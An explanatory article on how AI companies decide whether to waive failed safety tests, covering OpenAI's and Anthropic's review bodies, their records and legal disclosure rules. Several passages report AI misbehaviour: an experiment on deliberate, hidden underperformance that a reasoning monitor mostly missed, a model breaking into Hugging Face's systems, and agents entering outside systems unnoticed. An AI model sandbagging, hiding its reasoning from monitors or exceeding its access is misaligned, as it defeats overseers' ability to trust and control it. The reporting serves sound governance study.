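# Who decides when a failed safety test is waived, and how those decisions are recorded

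## What is a release gate, and what counts as waiving one?

A release gate is a check that a product, model, trial or flight must pass before moving to the next stage. Organisations that build rockets, drugs, software and artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release, and many set rules about which tests they must pass. When a product fails, people with authority must choose whether to hold the release or go ahead anyway. If they go ahead, they may or may not record who decided and why.

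The quality-management standard ISO 9000 defines "release" as "permission to proceed to the next stage of a process", a definition the European Union Agency for Railways reprints in its glossary entry *Release*. A company can therefore put a release gate before a training run, use by its own staff, or a sale, as well as before a public launch.

In 2023, AI companies began to publish release gates in safety frameworks, which are public policies on testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve state conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Most of the frameworks rely on verbal descriptions, but METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of numbers. xAI (2025), which develops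 the Grok models, said in August of that year that it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set of biology and chemistry queries.

### Hard gates and advisory gates

Some gates stop a release, and others only produce a warning. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three levels that operators can give to rules in Sentinel, a tool that automatically checks actions on a computer system against those rules. A rule might, for instance, allow staff to install new software only in business hours. If a rule is "advisory", a breach produces a warning or a log entry and the work continues. If it is "soft mandatory", a breach stops the work unless someone explicitly overrides the rule, and that person cannot later deny having done so. If it is "hard mandatory", a breach stops the work unless the rule is removed.

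HashiCorp's last category is a hard gate, where failure stops the release and the people running the gate have no discretion. Whoever can edit the rules still has discretion, so judging how hard a gate is requires knowing who that person is.

Sentinel also keeps the level separate from the text of the rule, so the same rule can be advisory in one place and mandatory in another. A company's safety policy may likewise state a rule without its level. For example, "the model must refuse 99% of harmful requests" gives the pass mark but doesn't specify whether a failure stops the launch, starts a discussion or goes into a log.

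### Failed tests and crossed thresholds

Companies test AI models for two different things, and a bad result means something different in each case. Tests of safeguards and behaviour measure whether a model does what its developer wants, such as refusing to help with a weapon or staying truthful under pressure to lie. A model that falls short has failed the test. Capability tests measure what a model is able to do, including things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A high score on these can reflect good engineering. If the score reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, the developer has a duty to the public to strengthen its safeguards, but neither the model nor the developer has failed at that point.

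Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, join the two kinds of measurement with an if-then rule. In their invented example, if a model solves at least 60% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, its developer must maintain a specified level of security, "level 3", to keep the yearly risk of serious economic damage under 1%. A model that scores 50% triggers no duty. If a model scores 65%, its developer complies as long as it has level 3 security. If its security is weaker, the developer fails to comply, and Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until its controls reach the required level.

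A company can still wrongly conclude that its model has not reached a threshold. The extra safeguards are then never required, and nobody tests them.

Labels do not always match this distinction. METR lists xAI among nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI's two numerical limits for deployment in August 2025 both concerned behaviour. One limited how often a model answered restricted questions. The other required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

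### Four ways past a bad result

Take an invented AI company that is about to launch a chat model. Its safety framework requires that the model comply with at most 10 of 1,000 harmful requests. The model complies with 14, and launch is six days away. This is a failed test: the model refuses less reliably than the company's own rule demands, whatever its capabilities. (xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 would have allowed up to 49 answers in 1,000, though to a different set of questions.)

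A release can still go ahead after a failed test if someone signs a waiver, reinterprets the result, fixes or restricts what the company releases, or changes the rule.

A waiver is a decision by someone with authority to proceed even though the product does not meet a stated requirement. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) defines it as a documented authorisation that frees a programme from a requirement already under configuration control, meaning that the requirement cannot be changed without formal approval. Permission granted before the requirement comes under that control is a "deviation". Quality managers use the term "concession", and the ISO 9000 definition in ERA's *Concession* adds that such permission generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use. In the example, a waiver would change neither the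 score nor the limit. The chief executive would sign a document stating that the model complied with 14 requests, that the limit is 10, and that the company will launch anyway.

Organisations allow waivers because tests give false alarms, so a product can miss a limit and still be safe enough to use. Delay also has drawbacks, and NASA staff who seek a waiver to avoid a delay mid-operation must compare the risk of the delay with the risk of the waiver.

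Permission to proceed does not establish who is responsible for the consequences, so organisations also use a risk acceptance, a signed statement that a named person knows of a remaining risk and accepts responsibility for it. NASA's standard separates approving a request from accepting its risk. A safety official's approval means only that the request falls within agency policy, and nobody may act on the request until a manager has accepted the risk.

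People also accept risks without signing anything. Under NASA's risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, acceptance can be deliberate or not, depending on whether the decision-makers saw the risk and took it into account. A manager who relaxes a safety requirement tacitly accepts the added risk and must justify the decision as if it were an open acceptance. OpenSSF's *Risk Acceptance*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source software security, covers only "a clearly documented decision". This narrower sense is the useful one for anyone who wants to check a decision later. xAI uses "risk acceptance criteria" differently, to mean the pass mark.

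The company can also get past the failure by reinterpreting the result. Reviewers might recheck the 14 answers and decide that five contained nothing harmful, which lowers the score to 9, so the model passes. They may well be right, since graders make mistakes. The company might also argue that the score matters less for this product. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, xAI saw no serious concern in the honesty results of its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 given the intended use, although its rule made no exception for use. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June explicitly allows interpretation, because the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including the reliability of the tests. Reinterpreting a result produces no waiver,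 because under the new interpretation the company has met its requirement.

A fix changes the model or the safeguards around it. Engineers might retrain the model or add a filter that blocks harmful answers, then run the 1,000 requests again and get 8. The second run is essential because the first score is for a system the company no longer intends to release.

A restriction leaves the model unchanged but limits who can use it or what they can use it for. xAI's 2026 framework includes this option, under which the company may limit full functionality to a small set of trusted parties, partners and government agencies. In the example, the company might launch on the planned day to 200 vetted business customers. The model would still comply with 14 of the 1,000 requests, so whether it still fails depends on which launches the rule covers. If the rule covers only public launches, it doesn't apply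 to the restricted one. If it covers every release, the company needs a waiver, and the restriction becomes a compensating control, a substitute protection used because the model did not meet the original requirement. The term comes from information security. The entry *compensating controls* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires the substitute to give "equivalent or comparable protection". Someone therefore has to argue that limiting the launch to 200 vetted customers protects the public about as well as four more refusals would.

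Finally, the company can change the rule. It might raise the limit from 10 to 15, or delete the number. A waiver usually covers one release, while a new limit applies to every later model as well. Someone who reads only the current version of the framework will find a model that passes. Rules also change for good reasons, such as a better test, so a change alone doesn't prove evasion. It can be hard to tell why a rule changed. For example, xAI (2025) kept both of its numerical limits in the 30 December edition of its framework. The June 2026 edition contains neither, and nothing in it connects their removal to a failed test.

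### Who tests, recommends, decides and vetoes

A release decision involves four roles. Someone runs the test, someone recommends what to do about the result, someone decides, and someone else may have the power to veto the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. With six days to go, the four roles in the invented company would stand as follows.

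| Role | What they would see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team (runs the test) | The 1,000 requests, the model's answers and the grade for each | Check the grading, repeat the test, report the score and any doubts about it |
| Safety group (recommends) | The score, the limit, the team's doubts and the product's other safeguards | Advise a delay, a fix, a restricted launch or a waiver with conditions |
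| Chief executive (decides) | The recommendation, the launch plan and the cost of a delay | Hold the launch, order a fix, restrict access, or sign the waiver and accept the risk |
| Board committee (can veto) | Whatever the executives send it, which may be a one-page summary | Ask for more evidence, or delay or stop the launch |

One person can hold several of these roles, particularly in a small company, but the arrangement then loses much of its value. Campos and colleagues want the senior managers who make risk decisions to be different people from those who advise on them. They argue that without independent advice, deadlines and performance targets will tend to take priority over safety. NASA requires the official who accepts the risk to be senior to the person who asked for the waiver, so a project engineer cannot both request a waiver and grant it.

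The line between advice and a veto can be unclear. At NASA, a "concurrence" is a formal record of someone's agreement, recommendation or opinion, and it carries no authority to approve a request or accept a risk. But under NASA's risk-management rules, if a technical authority (an official who judges the technical merits of a decision) disagrees with a manager's decision to accept a risk, the technical authority must send that decision one level up the hierarchy. The disagreement therefore prevents the manager from settling the matter alone, although the technical authority cannot stop the project alone.

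A veto lets the board committee in the example stop a launch that the chief executive has approved, but not order one that the chief executive has refused. The veto works only if the committee can use it before the launch. A committee that meets once a quarter, or first hears of the 14 answers after launch day, can criticise the decision but not prevent it.

An override occurs when a senior person or body reverses the recommendation of those who judged the test. HashiCorp uses the word for any explicit decision to pass a failed rule, which is closer to a waiver, but overrides and waivers can occur separately. If the safety group advises launching with a waiver and a month of extra monitoring, and the chief executive signs, there is a waiver but no override. If the group advises a two-week delay and the chief executive signs the waiver anyway, there are both. If the group recommends a launch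 and the board committee blocks it, the committee has overridden the group in favor of caution without waiving anything. If the evaluation team regrades the answers and reports 9, the launch can proceed with neither a waiver nor an override on file.

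## Who can overrule a failed safety test at the leading AI companies?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's safety reviewers. A committee of directors at the nonprofit that controls the company can then stop the release. The committee has this power mainly because of agreements OpenAI made with two state attorneys general in 2025.

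AI companies commonly plan for oversight, and METR lists accountability among the elements that their safety policies share. But some overseers can block a release, while others can only comment on it.

### How a test result becomes a recommendation

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A model at "Critical" could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, for example by helping an expert design a new biological weapon. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

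Staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, the protections against each route, how well they work, and the risk that remains.

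The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of launch. It has no option to recommend flatly against release, so a reviewer who thinks that no available safeguard is good enough would have to propose conditions that nobody can yet meet. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

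The group does make the final decision on some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. If the group decides that an update falls outside the framework, OpenAI can release it without either report.

### What the chief executive can do with the recommendation

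Appendix B of the framework defines "leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the document, also says that the SAG's guidance goes to leadership for a final decision. OpenAI puts no limit on who the designee can be, so the chief executive could choose the head of product instead of the head of safety.

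Under Appendix B, the chief executive can reject the SAG's advice without seeking a second opinion, referring the disagreement to the board, or meeting any other condition, whereas at NASA such a disagreement goes one level up.

Leadership may also decide without the SAG's participation, because OpenAI does not want the group to be able to "filibuster". That concern is sensible, since the group could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review, even though nobody gave it a veto. But the rule also lets leadership decide before the group has made a recommendation, in which case there is none to override.

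The framework includes a fast track meant for emergencies, not late launches. If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

Several of OpenAI's rules appear to be strict requirements. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a similar rule. That document, from May 2026, says OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless extra measures reduce the risk. Neither document contains a procedure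 for waiving these rules for a single release.

OpenAI's chief executive hardly needs a waiver, because the rules depend on words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable", and leadership makes the final judgement on whether a model satisfies them. Suppose a model reaches the High capability level in biology, and testers can get past its filter for dangerous questions in an afternoon. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds the filter insufficient and recommends launching only to vetted laboratories. The chief executive can accept that advice, pay for a better filter, or decide that the filter is good enough and launch to everyone. The last option would override the SAG, but it would not formally be a waiver, because the chief executive has found that the model meets the rules.

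Leadership also appoints the members of the SAG, which advises it, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive could therefore decline to reappoint a cautious member when the term ends. Leadership also controls the resources for testing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

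OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework because the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's next major model, Astra, seemed close to Critical in cybersecurity. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to its announcement of the framework's April 2025 edition. Four weeks later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety arguments it wants to require before training continues.

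OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November, mentions the same two bodies. The SAG may review decisions at each stage from research to public release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them, according to a summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The SAG also settles disagreements over whether to publish a safety incident, so it has more formal power over disclosing incidents than over releasing models.

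### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it with the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. With Altman as a member, the committee could hardly act as an independent check on him. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

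Under Appendix B, the SSC can review decisions and require reports from leadership. Only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

The agreements of October 2025 gave the committee its own veto. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and they let it proceed on several conditions. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safety measures, including halting a release. It can do so even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it can also stop a model that passed its tests. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the company's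 mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Public accounts differ on who has the final say. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) writes that the SSC makes the final decision on new models. Under Appendix B, leadership makes it, and OpenAI was still directing readers to that appendix for details of its deployment governance seven months after the agreements. The accounts are compatible if leadership's decision stands unless the SSC blocks it. But Appendix B does not require leadership to get the SSC's consent before a launch, so if the SSC says nothing, it has in effect allowed the release.

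| Body at OpenAI | Part in a release | What it can do after a bad result | Independent of management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions, but not block the launch | No, leadership appoints its members and chair |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides | Reject the recommendation and accept the remaining risk, with no special conditions | No |
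| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees and can veto | Require further safeguards or halt the release | Largely, since it belongs to the nonprofit and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board |
| Full board | Oversees | Reverse the decision or order another course | Appendix B sets no requirement |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Oversees risk for EU purposes | No stated power to halt a release | The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no requirement |

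Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever used its veto. Soon after the agreements, Kolter declined to say whether it had halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. A veto can influence releases even if the committee never uses it, because executives who expect a refusal may fix the model first. Private discussion may also make a delay easier for a company to accept. But outsiders cannot distinguish this kind of quiet influence from a committee approving everything. Kolter's committee came under scrutiny in September 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents had entered outside computer systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers, as described in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents either, Сизов wrote.

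The committee also relies on others to tell it when a release is going wrong. Its formal source of information is leadership, whose decisions it is supposed to check, but any OpenAI employee can also raise concerns about violations of the framework. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They addressed the letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety". They deny leaking to the press and write that they worked with outside organisations within the norms of the time. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, so it cannot settle whether the dismissals were fair. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, if employees are as afraid as the three believe, the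 committee will hear less from the people closest to the tests.

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is well able to question what executives tell it. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who made it. When he joined the board, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

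Christiano's appointment does not prove that the veto works. He called it neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's decisions do not meet that standard because they are confidential.

### Should executives have the last word?

Executives can act quickly. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A committee of outside directors would struggle to act that fast. Executives also know more about a release, because they see the test results alongside the launch plan and can find out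 what each fix would take. And if one person decides, the public knows whom to hold responsible, whereas committee members can blame each other.

The same executives are also responsible for revenue, which puts them under pressure to launch. A launch can bring in customers immediately, while the harm from a bad one may come months later and fall on people who have never used the product. Campos and colleagues want independent advice to counter that pressure, and a chief executive who sets the deadlines and appoints the advisers is especially exposed to it.

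The need for speed is also a better reason to let executives stop a model than to let them launch one. Executives should be able to halt dangerous work without waiting for a meeting. A launch against the SAG's advice is rarely so urgent, and a week's delay will usually lose the company money rather than make people less safe. But OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and if a model does this, holding it back leaves people exposed for longer. The argument that executives have better information is weaker, because they can send the committee the reports they receive. Their accountability depends on the public knowing who made the decision, and Appendix B allows the chief executive to pass the decision to a designee without naming that person publicly.

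A company can also require two executives to agree. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which version 3 has since replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, decided together whether to proceed. The Responsible Scaling Officer could therefore refuse a release that the chief executive wanted, though both were part of management. If they chose to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust beforehand, but they did not need approval from either. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors and could influence a release only through them.

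## What is written down, and who outside the company must be told?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Under the company's rules, such a release produces several internal documents and a system card, which is a public report on the model's safety tests. Only some of these could show that the chief executive had rejected the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

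### OpenAI's records of one release

The first record is the Capabilities Report. For each automated test in it, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists many of the scores beside their thresholds, so outsiders can check much of this part. Astra scored 56% on a set of 322 virology questions, where the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It scored 41% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. Astra crossed three of the four thresholds for High in biology and none of the four for Critical, so OpenAI treated it as High.

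The Safeguards Report comes next. OpenAI summarizes it in the system card, leaving out details that could help attackers. Neither report can show an override, because staff write both before the SAG gives its advice.

OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's advice separately, and promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the group's "decision and reasoning". Anyone who could compare that record with the launch could see whether leadership followed the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for the record, but OpenAI does not promise to publish it.

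OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with any other decisive context. It may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property. A company can also explain why it launched without mentioning that its reviewers had reasons not to launch.

Employees can find out more directly, by requesting a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If the SAG recommended that only vetted laboratories receive a model and OpenAI then released it to everyone, an employee with the summary could see the difference. But the framework doesn't give employees permission to share the summary, and few may want to put their names on a request if staff are as afraid to speak as the three dismissed safety researchers claimed in October.

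OpenAI added another record in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Before deploying a model, OpenAI documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate". This is close to a risk acceptance, but the framework does not require a named person to sign it. It also does not require the writer to record that the SAG disagreed, so a careless writer could leave out the SAG's objections.

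If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. However, OpenAI does not have to tell the public when its chief executive rejects the SAG's advice.

OpenAI's statements about Astra's approval don't make clear whether the SAG found the safeguards sufficient. Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that it believed they were, without mentioning the SAG. In the system card, OpenAI adds that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's "recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". This could mean that both the SAG and leadership found the safeguards sufficient, or that leadership did and the SAG made an unspecified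 recommendation. Nothing in the sentence suggests that they disagreed, but it would still be accurate if they had.

OpenAI reports in the card that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a general reluctance to publish bad news. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it. The card also includes a caveat from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI therefore discloses a serious weakness in the tests, but not whether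 anyone at the company thought it was a reason to wait.

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI amended Astra's card on three dates in September, correcting health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and removing a chart it considered confusing. It listed the changes in a dated log, which is good practice, but anyone who wants to know what the public could read on launch day needs a saved copy of the original.

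The promises about the SAG's reasoning and the employee summary may not last, because both are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August it would rewrite.

### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's main record is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. The report covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. If a significantly more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

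In a Risk Report, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Before approval, the company asks staff to criticize the draft, including any weak methods or missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this feedback and make the decision. They then send the decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

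Staff criticism therefore reaches people outside management in writing, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee, but it usually arrives after the decision. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own contribution to the risk is small compared with that of other companies' models.

Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance. The policy does not commit Anthropic to sharing the internal feedback with them, so an employee who objected to the draft may not learn how many colleagues also objected.

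Each Risk Report must also list noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards Anthropic had described, if they occurred since the previous report. This is the closest record at either company to a public list of waivers. But Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy, and one may not appear in a report until months after it happened.

Anthropic has published such a list before. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy updates page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic, the only judge of the risk, considered it minimal in each case. It also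 changed some of the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The public could see both the missed requirement and the looser one that replaced it.

### Outside reviewers and staff complaints

An outside reviewer can test that judgement. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, so METR could also examine what the public version left out. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The claim may still be true, but anyone can now read that a reviewer with access to non-public material found the argument for it inadequate. METR also published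 the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences.

Anthropic's policy requires a review like this only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. It had not done so for the August report, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), which urged the trust to request one next time.

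The rules for a required review are fairly strong. The trust approves the choice of reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. However, the policy does not entitle them to see staff feedback on the report, so they could report a disagreement with Anthropic without knowing that its employees had raised the same point.

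Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no leading AI company other than Anthropic gives such structured explanations for its decisions to proceed. But they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

Employees who think that Anthropic has breached its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it, anonymously or by name. Outside partners who test its models can apparently do so too. Anthropic investigates each report, documents its findings and updates the board every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board, and it may also tell the public. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that this is not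 a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Overriding internal advice may not breach a company's policy. Anthropic's policy gives the final decision to two executives, so they comply with it even if they reject every comment from staff. OpenAI's leadership also complies with its framework when it rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. OpenAI's reporting channel is slightly broader than Anthropic's because employees can raise concerns about how the company implements the framework, as well as about violations.

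| Record | Who can read it | Would an overruled recommendation show? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The SAG, with summaries or results in the system card | No, staff write them before the SAG advises |
| OpenAI's record of the SAG's reasoning | The board committee can require it | Yes, beside the terms of the launch |
| OpenAI's summary for employees | Employees who request it, with limits | Yes, unless OpenAI withholds that part |
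| OpenAI's justification for accepting risk | The framework names no readers | Possibly, but it need not mention dissent |
| OpenAI's system card | Everyone | Only if OpenAI chooses to include it |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Everyone, with redactions, and at least 200 staff in full | Only if Anthropic chooses to include it |
| Staff feedback on the Risk Report | The two deciding executives, the board and the trust | Yes |
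| External review of the Risk Report | Everyone, apart from confidential details | It shows the reviewer's objections, not those of staff |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Designated recipients, with updates to the board | Only if the override also broke the policy |

### California and New York

Companies wrote these promises themselves and can change them. California made some of them legal duties in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

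Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to get around a failed test by quietly changing the rule. The invented company that raised its limit from 10 harmful answers to 15 would have to explain the change publicly, although its explanation could be vague.

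The company must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of its release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. OpenAI's Model Report serves this purpose. California also requires the company to send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries do not go to the public.

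None of these documents has to include the advice of the company's own reviewers. Under SB 53, a company does not have to disclose that it released a model against that advice.

The law could still apply to some overrides indirectly. A company violates it by failing to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework made its reviewers' approval mandatory, launching without that approval would break the law. At OpenAI, an override alone would not be a violation. This gives companies a reason to write flexible frameworks, and it means disputes such as the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depend on exactly what the company had promised.

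SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A company that overrode its reviewers could choose not to disclose this, but it would take a legal risk if it announced that the reviewers had endorsed the launch.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A decision to release a model is not an incident, so if the model later caused a disaster, the company would have to report the disaster but not that someone had warned against the launch. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

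An employee could fill that gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A SAG member who thought an override was dangerous in this sense could report it even if it broke no rule. The provision does not cover disclosures to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and brief directors and officers at least quarterly.

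New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and the 2026 amendments dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act does not require a company to disclose that it overruled its reviewers either.

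### The European Union

The EU comes closer to requiring disclosure, but the disclosure goes to a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" (severe, large-scale) risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to proceed only if a model meets them. If it does not, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. The chapter has no procedure for launching a model whose risk the company has declared unacceptable. However, the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, as in OpenAI's framework.

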